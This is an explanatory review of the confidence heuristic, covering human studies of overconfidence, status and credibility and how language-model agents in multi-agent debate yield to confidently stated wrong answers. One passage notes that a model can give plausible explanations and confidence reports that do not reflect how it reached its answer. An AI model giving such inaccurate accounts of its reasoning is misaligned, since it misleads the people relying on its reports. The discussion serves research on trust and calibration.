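# The confidence heuristic in human groups and among language-model agents

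## What confidence, accuracy and status mean, and how agents deliberate

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign that the speaker knows or is right. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found Thai Break much better than Pasta Milestone. Ben knows nothing about either. If he suggests Pasta Milestone, Ava will probably object more confidently than he can reply. Even if she never mentions her sister, Ben does well to treat her confidence as evidence and agree to Thai Break.

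Now suppose that Ava has no such sister and just sounds sure of most things. Ben still gives way. The pair does no better than if they had tossed a coin, and Ben may keep thinking that Ava knows about food. Researchers who study the heuristic ask whether the people who gain influence in a group are those who know or those who sound as if they do, whether speakers' certainty tracks their accuracy, and what happens to the group's answer when it doesn't. Psychologists have studied these questions in people for decades. More recently, computer scientists have studied them in language-model agents, which are programs that run on a large language model and can plan, use tools and exchange messages with other such programs.

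### Where the term comes from

J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as pure theory. Their model, as Pulford and colleagues describe it, concerns people who want the same outcome but hold information of different quality. It assumes that listeners find a statement more persuasive the more confidently the speaker makes it, and that speakers follow a social norm of expressing confidence in proportion to how sure they are, which depends on how much they know. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that under these conditions people exchange information efficiently and reliably settle on the option that is best for all of them.

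The result holds only when its conditions are met. A used-car dealer may well know more about the car than the customer, but their interests are opposed, so the customer has little reason to be persuaded when the dealer confidently promises five more years of driving. The heuristic also matters more when people cannot prove their answers. Someone who merely sees that two faces look alike has little to offer the others except how sure she is, whereas someone with a proof can persuade them without sounding confident.

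Nine years later Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used the same name without knowing of the earlier paper. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, each of whom judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One advisor's confidence roughly matched his results, and the other was overconfident. Each time, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. His confidence made him seem more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment it also affected how many of his judgments the students thought were correct.

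The term "confidence heuristic" has a wider and a narrower meaning. Thomas and McFadyen use it to cover both speaker and listener, and in their account it works because speakers are honest about how sure they are. Price and Stone use it for an assumption the listener makes, which may be false. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) uses the narrower meaning and contrasts the heuristic with the calibration hypothesis, which holds that overconfident speakers lose credibility once others learn how accurate they are.

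Pulford and colleagues tested the wider version of the confidence heuristic. In their third experiment, pairs of participants judged the sizes of simple shapes, with two possible answers on each trial. One member of each pair had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and they could confer before answering separately. Members with strong evidence reported an average confidence of 82 out of 100, against 71 for members with weak evidence. On 85% of trials, the pair agreed on the answer that the strong evidence favoured. Some of this agreement was luck, since a partner who ignored the conversation and guessed would have matched about half the time, but the pair settled on the other answer in only about 10% of trials. Among members with weak evidence, the more dominant and less open ones persuaded their partners more often.

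### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence higher than performance warrants, and psychologists distinguish three forms of it. If a player at a pub quiz thinks she got eight out of ten questions right but got five, that is *overestimation*. If she thinks she came second among eight players but came sixth, that is *overplacement*. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that a belief is true. For example, when asked for ranges that she is 90% sure contain the populations of various cities, she might give ranges so narrow that half of them miss.

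The forms of overconfidence do not have to occur together. Prims and Moore (2017, *Overconfidence over the lifespan*) found little evidence that overestimation or overplacement is related to age, but their results suggest that people become more certain with age that they know the truth. On hard tasks, people often overestimate their own scores but rank themselves below others, because they do not account for others finding the task hard too.

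Experiments on status mostly measure overplacement by asking people how they rank and comparing their answers with test results. Studies of language models usually compare a model's stated confidence in each separate answer with the share of answers it gets right. These ratings cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, and they do not measure overplacement. "Overconfident people gain status" and "language models are overconfident" can therefore both be true but refer to different kinds of overconfidence.

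### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties determine whether a speaker's confidence is useful to a listener. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a speaker is well calibrated, 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. A speaker can have either without the other. For example, four speakers might each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

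| What the speaker claims | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sure of every answer | Poor: 95% claimed, 60% right | None |
| 60% sure of every answer | Perfect | None |
| 90% sure of the 60 right answers, 80% sure of the 40 wrong ones | Poor: none of the 80% claims is right | Perfect: every right answer comes with more confidence than any wrong one |
| 90% sure of 50 answers, 45 of them right; 30% sure of the other 50, 15 of them right | Perfect | Good |

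A speaker whose stated confidence always equals their overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence gives no hint of which answers to believe, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to measure how far one can trust such systems. For example, a speaker who is right 60% of the time could claim to be 60% sure of every answer.

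Poor calibration is easier to correct for than confidence that doesn't track accuracy. A listener who knows the habits of the speaker who says 90% or 80% can treat 80% as a warning, but has no such signal from someone who says 95% every time. In *The many faces of confidence*, Cavalan (2026) uses the term "confidence sensitivity" for a very similar property in people, the extent to which their confidence is informative about their true abilities, and argues that in many settings a lack of it may do as much harm as overconfidence. Some listeners seem to notice variation in confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments in which advisors who make several predictions can appear more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more.

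Psychologists often use the word "calibration" loosely. Sah and colleagues call an advisor well calibrated if high confidence goes with being right and low confidence with being wrong, which is closer to discrimination. One of their "well-calibrated" advisors is about 30% confident and wrong five times out of five while participants are learning how accurate he is. By the stricter definition, which requires confidence to match the rate of being right, he is overconfident by about 30 percentage points. The calibration hypothesis takes its name from the loose sense, but discussions of whether a language model is calibrated normally use the strict one.

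### Status and yielding

Status is the respect and influence that a group gives to a member. Yielding is the narrower act of replacing one's own answer with a peer's after hearing or reading it, whether or not the peer is right. Ben yields when he agrees to Thai Break. Ava has status if he also lets her choose next month's restaurant and asks her about hotels.

Persuasion and status differ often enough that experimenters measure them separately. Sah and colleagues asked participants to estimate people's weights from photographs, showed them an advisor's estimate and stated confidence, and let them revise. They measured persuasion by how far participants moved their estimates. At the end, participants also rated the advisor on statements such as "I trusted my advisor" and "My advisor was competent". These ratings are closer to a measure of status, though they concern one advisor rather than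 a place in a group. The researchers expected the two measures to agree only loosely, since a person may dislike an overconfident advisor and still move towards his estimates.

Yielding depends on the listener as well as the speaker. The preprint *Own and others' confidence in social information use* reports two tasks, with 203 and 213 participants from the United States, in which people made an estimate, saw a peer's estimate and confidence, and could then adjust their own. Confident peers led them to compromise or copy more often. The peer's confidence had the most effect on people who were unsure of themselves.

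Most studies of language-model agents measure only yielding. The researcher records an agent's answer, shows it a peer's answer, and records whether the agent switches. Because the exchange ends after one question, a high rate of switching doesn't show whether the confident agent would have more influence on the next question. Switching isn't a fault in itself, since discussion is meant to help agents replace wrong answers with right ones. Two agents may also reach the same answer independently, so researchers need to know what each agent answered before the exchange. Lin and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which researchers reconstruct who read whose messages and work out whether an agent would have voted differently without those messages.

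### One round of debate

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Suppose a researcher asks three agents how many prime numbers lie between 20 and 40. The right answer is four (23, 29, 31 and 37).

Each agent first answers the question without seeing anything from the others, usually giving some reasoning. Suppose two agents answer four, while a third mistakes 39 for a prime and writes that the answer is definitely five.

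Next, a controlling program copies each agent's answer into the prompts of the other two (a prompt is the text a model receives before it writes). Some designs pass on the agent's reasoning as well as its conclusion. According to the research that Lin and colleagues review, debate does not always help, and how much it helps depends partly on whether agents see each other's reasoning, the number of rounds and the order of speaking.

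In the revision step, each agent receives the question, its own first answer and those of its peers, then answers again. Yielding happens at this step. For example, if one of the agents that counted correctly switches to five and the agent that began with five keeps its answer, the correct answer loses its majority. The program may repeat the exchange and the revision several times.

In the last step, aggregation, the program combines the final answers into one, most simply by counting them. Here the group answers five, although two of its three members had the right answer before any of them read the others' answers. Some systems instead give more weight to the votes of more confident agents, which creates a second way for a firmly worded mistake to affect the result.

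### Reading an agent's confidence

An agent's confidence can show in its wording, in a number, or in how the model behaves when it isn't asked about confidence. An agent might say "definitely five" or "I think five", for example. Researchers can get a number by asking the agent to add a percentage to its answer, which takes almost no extra effort. Wording and numbers together make up *stated confidence*.

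*Implicit confidence* is certainty that the researcher infers from the model's own probabilities or from how often it repeats an answer. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment. A researcher with access to those probabilities can look up the one assigned to an answer such as "four". Without that access, the researcher can ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If "four" comes back seven times, the implicit confidence is 70%. This takes ten runs of the model, while asking it to state its confidence as a number takes one. The researcher also has to group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.

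These readings can disagree. For example, an agent that writes "definitely five" might answer five in only four runs out of ten. Lin and colleagues warn that a model can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, and that its confidence reports come from a similar process. These reports may match the model's accuracy on average and still be a poor guide to any particular answer.

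Agents in a debate normally see only each other's stated confidence, unless the designer passes more along. DebUnc, one of the systems in the survey, attaches a measure of the sender's uncertainty to each message so that the receiving agent gives unreliable messages less weight. In the shapes experiment, Pulford and colleagues found that pairs of people who could only type to each other did about as well as pairs who talked face to face. But those pairs also had timing as a cue. The member with strong evidence was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials, and members who suggested an answer first more often also persuaded their partners more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Agents that all answer at once cannot give this cue, and when agents speak in turn, the program usually fixes the order, so speaking first is not a sign of better evidence.

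## The view that overconfidence wins status even when it is wrong

In the shapes experiment, the partner with better evidence tended to sound surer, so the other was usually right to yield. But people can also sound sure without good evidence. The *status-enhancement account* is the theory that overconfidence is common partly because it wins people status, as when Ava wins Ben's respect merely by sounding sure.

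The main evidence comes from six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012). Psychologists had mostly explained people's belief that they are better than others by a wish to keep their self-esteem high, aided by biases in attention, memory and cognition. Anderson and colleagues proposed status as an additional explanation, arguing that overconfidence brings people status and that wanting status makes people overconfident.

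### Why groups might reward the wrong people

In an earlier working paper, *Overconfidence and the Attainment of Status in Groups*, Anderson and Brion (2010) reason that people who share a task want it to go well, so they give respect and influence to whoever seems best at it. But they can't observe ability directly. Even among people who know each other well, peers' ratings of a person's cognitive ability correlate only modestly with that person's test scores. Group members therefore rely on cues such as a louder voice, emphatic gestures, firm opinions and apparent comfort with the task.

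Overconfident people show more of these cues because people act on what they believe about themselves. Suppose four friends are lost on a hike and one wrongly thinks he is the best map reader. He will probably take the map, speak first and sound calm about the route. He looks much like someone who can read maps, so his friends think he is competent and let him lead. If the path turns out to have good signposts, they may never find out that he wasn't the best map reader.

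Anderson and Brion tested this reasoning in three studies of pairs and groups, including teams that worked together for 15 weeks. In one study, participants judged people's personality traits from photographs, and the researchers compared each participant's objective score with their own estimate of how they ranked among other students. Overconfident people gained more status because others mistakenly saw them as more competent.

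Under this theory, group members can be sensible and the overconfident person can be honest. The hikers make sensible use of poor evidence, and Anderson and Brion distinguish overconfidence, a genuine error about oneself, from deliberate boasting. Genuine belief may even work better than faking. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) cites an argument by William von Hippel and Robert Trivers that people who know they are faking confidence may waver or reveal some self-doubt, while people who believe in themselves will not.

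An experiment that Moore and Bazerman describe suggests that people find it hard to stop trusting confidence. Researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that they had done very well on a maths test, and told others that they had done poorly. Observers then bet money on which group would do better on a maths quiz. They bet on the confident group even though they knew that chance had decided who was confident, and they lost money because the two groups performed about equally well.

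Older research on inflated self-views seems to point the other way. For example, when people thought they had more status in a group than the others thought they had, the others disliked them more and were more likely to ostracise them. Anderson and Brion attribute the conflict to differences in what researchers compare a person's self-view with. Some compare it with how the person sees others, which doesn't separate an inflated self-view from a justified one. The studies that found dislike compared it with how others see the person. That comparison builds in part of the result, because someone whose peers think little of him will show a large gap even if he judges his own ability correctly. Anderson and Brion compared self-views with test scores, which don't depend on whether anyone likes the person.

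### Six studies of overconfidence and status

In the first study of Anderson and colleagues (2012), 38 pairs did a map task. Each person took a short ability test and rated their own performance, and after working together the partners rated each other. They measured overconfidence as the part of a self-rating that the person's test score did not explain. It correlated .36 with how competent the partner thought the person was and .26 with the status the partner gave them. The correlations for actual ability were .39 and .33, so overconfidence predicted people's reputations nearly as well as ability did. With only 76 participants, the estimates are rough, and the true correlation with status could plausibly be anywhere from about .04 to .46.

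People who work together for an hour in a laboratory have little chance to notice that a partner is less able than he or she seems. In the second study, Anderson and colleagues followed 243 MBA students in 48 teams for seven weeks, and the more overconfident students again had higher status. Seven weeks is long enough for first impressions to fade, but team members may never learn whose ideas were wrong. The theory predicts that the advantage will last in longer-lived groups if members still can't check each other's ability.

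A correlation between overconfidence and status can't show which came first. People in high-status positions receive disproportionately positive feedback, which can inflate their opinions of themselves. In their third study, Anderson and colleagues therefore gave one member of each pair false feedback that supported a high opinion of their own ability before the pair worked together. These members received an average status rating of 4.74, compared with 4.10 for the control group.

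In the fourth study, Anderson and colleagues examined which behaviours link a person's private opinion of themselves to other people's respect. They used a "lens" analysis, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea that people perceive hidden qualities through a lens of visible cues. For each behaviour, the researcher checks whether overconfident people do it more and whether observers take it as a sign of competence. A behaviour can explain the effect only if both are true, so frowning more would not help overconfident people if nobody thought it a sign of ability.

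Overconfident people showed several behaviours that met both conditions. They talked more, used a more confident tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed calmer and more relaxed. They did not have to say they were good at the task. Some of this behaviour also helps a group. A member who offers six suggestions gives the others more to work with than one who offers none, even if both know equally little. Overconfident people may therefore deserve some of the status they gain, because they take part more. Anderson and Brion's definition of status makes this more likely, because it includes how much a person contributes as well as respect, influence and leadership.

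Studies 5 and 6 examined the causes of overconfidence. Anderson and colleagues measured people's desire for status in one study and manipulated it in the other, and found that wanting status made people more overconfident. This result fits the theory, but the theory requires that overconfident people sincerely believe they are better, and a questionnaire rating doesn't show whether they do. Someone who wants to impress might simply report a higher rank. Anderson and colleagues suggest only that people "might" so often believe they are better than others because it helps them gain status.

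### Could the overconfident people in Study 1 really be better?

Study 1 depends on separating overconfidence from ability, but its ability test was short and had a reliability of .66, so about a third of the variation in scores was noise. If two people each locate six cities out of ten, and one thinks she did very well while the other thinks he did about average, the method counts her as more overconfident. But if people know anything about their own ability, she is also more likely to be a good map reader who had a bad test, and her partner may judge her competent because she is good at the task.

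The size of this problem can be worked out under simple assumptions. Let a person's self-rating S equal *b*A + O, where A is true ability, O is genuine overconfidence and *b* is how strongly self-ratings follow ability. The test score T equals A + E, where E is luck. When a researcher fits a line that predicts self-ratings from test scores, luck flattens its slope from *b* to .66*b*. The remainder, which the researcher takes as overconfidence, is then

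S − .66*b*T = O + .34*b*A − .66*b*E

The remainder contains genuine overconfidence (O), but also about a third of the true ability that went into the self-rating. Luck on the test enters with a minus sign, so an unlucky person looks more overconfident than they are.

If partners responded only to true ability, and self-ratings correlated .5 with it, the remainder would still correlate about .09 with perceived competence and .08 with status. The observed correlations were .36 and .26, so leftover ability would account for between a quarter and a third of each. The .5 is probably too high, since Moore and Bazerman describe the usual link between confidence and performance as not strong. Even if people knew their own ability perfectly, the figures would be about .28 and .24, which would account for most of the correlation with status but not all of the correlation with competence.

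The calculation gives only a rough estimate of the problem's size, partly because the sample was small. It also leaves out abilities that the test did not measure. A participant might rate herself highly because she knows a lot of geography beyond the tested cities, and her partner might notice this while they work. The measure of overconfidence would then include more real ability than one would estimate from the reliability figure.

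The same problem makes many examples of successful overconfidence hard to interpret. Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman coded the speeches of American presidential candidates and found that the more optimistic candidate won nine out of ten elections. But as Moore and Bazerman point out, an incumbent in a strong economy has good reason to be optimistic and is also likely to win. Researchers would need to know how good the candidates' prospects were to tell whether the optimism itself attracted votes.

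Study 3 avoids this objection because the researchers decided who received the false feedback, so the two groups should have had about the same real ability on average. The comparison doesn't subtract ability from self-ratings, so it doesn't need a precise ability test. The maths experiment is evidence against the possibility that flattering feedback makes people work better and so earn the extra status. Its researchers also tried trivia quizzes, physical endurance, athletic performance and attention, and raising people's confidence didn't change how well they did on any of them.

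The false feedback in Study 3 maintained people's existing overconfidence without increasing it, while the control group's feedback made that group less overconfident. The 0.64-point difference is therefore between people who kept an inflated view of themselves and people who had just lost one. This is close to the comparison the theory needs, since it predicts that an overconfident person would have less status if they saw themselves accurately. But the experiment doesn't show whether raising a modest person's confidence with flattering feedback would win them status.

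The control group may also have been reacting to disappointment. People who have just learned that they are worse at something than they thought may talk less for the next half hour, while people who have always been realistic about their ability might talk as much as anyone. Adding a group whose members judged themselves accurately from the start would help separate the effect of being realistic from the effect of hearing bad news.

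### What happens when the group finds out

Another objection is that overconfidence wins status only until other people learn the truth. The hiker who can't read maps may keep his friends' respect on a signposted path, but not after getting them lost. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) tested this objection themselves in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*. They noted that in the earlier studies people were unlikely to discover each other's actual ability. So they put people in groups of four and, midway through the experiment, told the groups how their members truly ranked.

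Kennedy and colleagues then compared how closely status followed confidence and performance before and after the announcement. Before it, the coefficient was .33 for confidence and .20 for performance. Afterwards, the coefficient for confidence fell to .27, which was only marginally significant, and the coefficient for performance rose to .51. Each coefficient holds the other factor constant, so the one for confidence compares people who perform equally well. Among them, the more confident person is also the more overconfident.

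The table uses the coefficients to predict the status of different kinds of member, in standard deviations from the average. The predictions assume that the coefficients are standardised and that each member is one standard deviation above or below the average on confidence and on performance. Kennedy and colleagues did not observe these values directly.

| Member | Before the group learns the ranks | After |
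|---|---|---|
| Confident and skilled | +.53 | +.78 |
| Confident but unskilled | +.13 | −.24 |
| Skilled but unconfident | −.13 | +.24 |
| Unskilled and unconfident | −.53 | −.78 |

Before members' actual skill is announced, the confident but unskilled member has more status than the skilled but unconfident one. The announcement reverses their positions, which helps the group a lot with what matters most to it, following its better members. But the confident but unskilled member still has considerably more status than an equally unskilled member who never claimed to be skilled.

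Once everyone knows the ranks, overconfident people seem to have no less status than equally skilled people who are less confident. The data support this claim quite well, since a status penalty would appear as a negative coefficient for confidence and the estimate was positive (.27). The data also lean toward the stronger claim that overconfident people keep higher status than those equally skilled people, but the result was marginal and leaves real doubt. Some later articles cite the study as if it had settled the stronger claim.

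The data don't show that the reward disappears either. The drop from .33 to .27 is small, and a result can go from clearly significant to marginal without a real change in the effect. The coefficient for performance rose much more. The groups seem to have given more weight to the new information without giving much less weight to confidence.

The announcement may also have revealed less than it seems to. A true ranking shows group members that someone came third, but it exposes her overconfidence only if they remember how sure she seemed and hold it against her. Real groups sometimes get much clearer evidence, such as a colleague's written promise that a project would finish by June. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, advisors gave explicit percentages that participants could check against results, which made it easier to see when someone had claimed too much.

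Groups might also see through an overconfident member on their own. Anderson and Brion suggested that skilled people may judge others' skill better, which would make overconfidence less useful among experts. They also suggested that a person may need at least moderate ability to benefit from overconfidence.

### Overconfidence that spreads

*The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people pick up the confidence of those around them. Most discussions of status instead treat the other members of a group as an audience who see a confident person and decide how much respect to give. The study measured overplacement, as most of the research on status does.

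Cheng and colleagues also considered an opposite prediction, based on *dominance complementarity*. According to this idea, people often respond to assertive behaviour by becoming more submissive, which spares a pair a quarrel over who is in charge. If confidence works the same way, a person who meets an overconfident partner should become less sure of themselves. In six studies, Cheng and colleagues found the reverse. Randomly paired people converged on similar levels of overconfidence about how they ranked, and in a controlled experiment, people who observed an overconfident peer became more overconfident themselves.

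The effect was still present days later and carried over to different kinds of task. It also passed along a chain of people, so one person's overconfidence could reach someone they had never met. Participants did not report being aware of it. But people picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group. Cheng and colleagues did not try to establish how overconfidence spreads, but they suggest that the cause is probably a mixture of following the local norm, fear of standing out, and copying people who seem prestigious, including confident people.

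These results complicate the status-enhancement account by suggesting another reason why overconfidence is common. People might become overconfident by spending time with overconfident colleagues, whether or not anyone respects them for it. The results also suggest that a confident person's advantage may shrink over time. If all four members of a group come to believe they rank first, confidence no longer sets any of them apart. Moore and Bazerman describe a similar process in politics as a confidence "arms race", in which candidates try to sound surer than their rivals. If every candidate ends up expressing as much confidence as possible, voters learn nothing from their confidence.

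Deference and transmission can happen together. Ben might let Ava choose the restaurant because she sounds sure, and a week later be more confident in his own taste than he has reason to be. This could be worse for the group than deference alone. Cheng and colleagues argue that groups need some people with realistic or even low opinions of themselves to slow down risky decisions, and transmission leaves fewer of them. They give the energy company Enron as an example of a culture where overconfidence spread. Low confidence could spread in the same way, though Cheng and colleagues focused on increases in confidence.

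In 1993, Paul Paese and Maryellen Kinnaly had participants take a knowledge test, then retake it while looking at a supposed peer's answers and stated certainty. Participants who saw a confident but inaccurate peer became more overconfident. However, many participants copied the peer's answers the second time, so their higher certainty may have reflected trust in the peer rather than greater trust in themselves. They did rate the overconfident peer as more knowledgeable. The same ambiguity arises when measuring whether agents grow more confident during a debate, since an agent may be reporting its certainty about an answer it took from another agent. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people how their own performance ranked, which they could not learn from a peer's answers.

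### How well the findings hold up

A large replication has tested part of this view, the claim that people find a confident speaker more convincing. In 2010, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala reported experiments in which people without expertise were more persuasive when they sounded certain, while experts were more persuasive when they expressed some uncertainty. If this were generally true, the confidence heuristic would help amateurs and hurt experts.

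Other researchers repeated the second of these experiments with 1,018 participants as a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before data collection. Participants read a restaurant recommendation from an expert or a non-expert who did or did not sound certain. The replication did not find the earlier difference between experts and non-experts. Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations and non-experts by 0.10, though the second effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Overall, certainty made reviewers more persuasive by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.36).

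An effect of 0.18 is small. A randomly chosen reader of a review that expressed certainty would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of an uncertain one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if certainty made no difference. The researchers also extended the experiment to account for the reasons reviewers gave for being certain or uncertain. In this analysis the effect was 0.25, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.37, and it did not depend on the reasons or on how strongly the reader disliked open questions.

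These results support the confidence heuristic but suggest that wording alone has only a small effect. The correlation of .26 between overconfidence and status in Study 1 corresponds very roughly to a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, two or three times as large as the effect of wording. Part of the gap may be real, because a partner sees someone's posture, hears their tone and notices how often they speak, while the reader of a restaurant review sees only a few sentences. The outcomes also differ, since one is agreement with a single recommendation and the other is status. But small studies often overestimate effects, and Study 1 had only 38 pairs.

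The evidence on status comes largely from one group of collaborators. Anderson co-wrote the papers of 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2020, and Brion and Moore each co-wrote several of them. Other teams have reported parts of the pattern. For example, Belmi and colleagues in 2020 and Ronay and colleagues in 2019 linked overconfidence to behaviour that observers read as a sign of competence and leadership potential. As of 2026, there appears to be no published attempt to directly replicate the 2012 experiments. This matters most for Study 3, whose random assignment provides the best evidence that overconfidence causes the gain in status.

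## The view that confidence is a fair signal and overconfidence is punished once exposed

The hikers who trusted the wrong map reader may have been unlucky. Most people who sound sure of a route do know it, so following them is a good habit. If the confident hiker then leads his friends into a bog, they will trust him less than a friend who had admitted to being unsure. People who take this view accept that overconfidence can win influence for a while, but they expect it to backfire once others see how often the person was wrong.

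### When following the confident person pays

The shapes experiment described earlier was the last of three that Pulford and colleagues ran to test whether confidence leads pairs to good decisions. In the first, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect, of the kind British police build from a witness's description, and both saw the same nine photographs. On 16 of the 23 trials, one student's likeness strongly resembled one photograph, while the other's did not resemble any of them much. The students could talk for up to two minutes but could not show each other their likenesses. Then each wrote down an answer. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

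The second experiment, with 41 pairs, kept these payments but used simple shapes. Each student had to say which of two test shapes was closer in size to a target. One student's target was close in size to one of the test shapes, and the other's was midway between the two. The third experiment used the same shapes with 39 pairs, some talking face to face and others by instant message. Pulford and colleagues also gave the materials to people working alone, and their choices show roughly what each member would have chosen without a partner.

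| Share of trials | Faces | Shapes, second experiment | Shapes, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with strong evidence chose the right answer alone | 73% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| People with weak evidence chose it alone | 7% | 53% | 53% |
| Pair agreed on the right answer | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Pair agreed on another answer | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| Pair disagreed | 7% | 6% | 6% |

Pairs did much worse with faces than with shapes, mostly because the faces were harder. If the badly informed member had always copied what the informed member would have chosen alone, pairs would have agreed on the right face about 73% of the time and on the right shape about 90% of the time. This difference accounts for about 17 of the 25 percentage points between the two tasks. Pulford and colleagues suggest that discussion explains the rest. Faces gave people a lot to discuss, such as ears, hairstyles and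 possible earrings, and badly informed partners sometimes talked informed members out of a correct choice. Shapes gave them little to discuss except how sure they were.

Pairs agreed on a wrong shape about as often as informed people choose the wrong shape alone, so most of those cases may be the informed member's own mistakes. The shapes experiments show little sign of ignorant partners regularly overruling knowledgeable ones.

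The payments encouraged agreement, since a student who held out earned nothing even when right. People would probably give way less often if each were paid only for their own accuracy. But the rule applied equally to both members, so it doesn't explain why the badly informed one usually gave way.

It is harder to show that the partners were persuaded by confidence. Pulford and colleagues varied confidence only indirectly, through the evidence, and asked about it only after the pair had talked. They had good reason to wait, since people who commit to a first answer tend to stick to it. But a student who describes a matching pair of eyebrows may persuade a partner by the description rather than by confidence. The transcripts do contain clear cases of the confidence heuristic. One student put the chance of being right at 75 to 80%, and the partner replied that this was a lot higher than their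 own figure and accepted the answer. The shapes experiments are better evidence, because the students had few reasons to give each other and the informed member still prevailed.

### Why common interest matters

In these experiments, people who bluff can expect to earn less. Suppose a student with a poor likeness of the suspect has an informed partner. Based on the figures for people working alone, the student can expect about 35p from the trial by deferring to the partner. If the student instead pretends to be certain and the partner defers, they will usually agree on the wrong face, and the student can expect about 21p. Both members do best when each sounds only as sure as their evidence allows.

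If the experimenter instead pays the badly informed student 40p whenever the partner accepts the student's answer, right or wrong, the student should sound certain on every trial, and a sensible partner would learn nothing from that certainty. Economists call statements of this kind *cheap talk*, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. The used-car dealer is in this position. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisors are too, since they earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Pulford and colleagues leave open whether the heuristic still works when people partly cooperate and partly compete.

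Common interest removes the motive to bluff, but it doesn't stop sincere mistakes. A student who wrongly believes they are good with faces will sound sure and cost the pair money. The status-enhancement account is mainly about such people, and the three experiments don't show how often a pair would catch them. Because the experimenters decided who had good evidence, confidence and knowledge were bound to match more closely than they may outside the laboratory.

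### What could keep a speaker honest

Confidence can still be informative between people with opposed interests if overclaiming is punished later. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe a confident statement as a commitment in which the speaker invites others to rely on a claim and risks their own reputation if it proves false. They cite a 2017 study by Vullioud and colleagues, which found that an error damaged a speaker's reputation more when listeners had believed the claim because of the speaker's expressed commitment than when they had believed it for other reasons, such as the speaker's past accuracy.

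A small calculation shows what this depends on. Let *G* be what a speaker gains by sounding sure instead of tentative, *L* what the speaker loses when listeners discover a confident error, *p* the chance that the claim is right, and *q* the chance that listeners find out if it is wrong. Sounding sure pays when

*G* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *G* / (*qL*)

Suppose the loss from being caught in an error is five times the gain from sounding sure. If listeners discover every error, only speakers who are more than 80% likely to be right benefit from sounding sure, so their confidence is worth listening to. If listeners discover half of the errors, the threshold falls to 60%. If they discover one in five, it falls to zero, and anyone with any chance of being right benefits from sounding sure.

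The calculation assumes that speakers know their own chances. A sincerely overconfident speaker overestimates *p* and takes the risk anyway, so exposure serves less to deter such people than to help listeners learn whom to ignore. Both effects depend heavily on how large *L* is and how often listeners find out that a speaker was wrong.

### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

In 2007 and 2008, Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and others used imaginary court cases to test how much credibility confident speakers lose after an error. According to Sah and colleagues, participants read testimony from witnesses who differed in confidence, then learned that a witness had made an error. The error greatly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a cautious one's. Tenney and her co-authors concluded that people begin with a *presumption of calibration*, meaning they assume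 that a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy until they see evidence against it. Before they see such evidence, this presumption predicts the same behaviour as the confidence heuristic.

In one of the 2008 experiments, a confident witness who had made an error regained his credibility once participants learned that he had had good reason to make it. Pozzi and Mazzarella repeated this experiment online and added a new version in which the witnesses were right only by luck. Participants read two statements about a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault but named the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. Only one of them was sure about the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose statement they believed. They did this before learning anything more, again after learning whether the witnesses were right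 about the passenger, and a third time after learning what evidence the witnesses had had.

In one version, both witnesses had named the wrong man, but that man had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the other, both were right, but camera footage showed that the passenger had his back turned, so neither could have seen his face. Each version had just over 100 participants.

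| What participants knew | Confident witness's credibility | Hesitant witness's credibility | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Version with the wrong man* | | | |
| The statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| They had good reason to be wrong | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Version with the right man* | | | |
| The statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
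| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| They could not have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

One confident error reversed which witness participants found more credible. Most now believed the hesitant witness's statement about who caused the crash, though they had learned nothing new about the cause.

Listeners also mostly forgave a confident witness who had been wrong for a good reason. His credibility stayed slightly below where it had started, whereas in the 2008 experiment it recovered fully. The confident witness who had been right by luck ended up with less credibility than the one who had been wrong with good evidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that it matters more for a speaker's confidence to match the evidence than to match the outcome. This is a sensible rule for listeners, since a correct guess gives them no reason to expect the speaker to guess correctly again.

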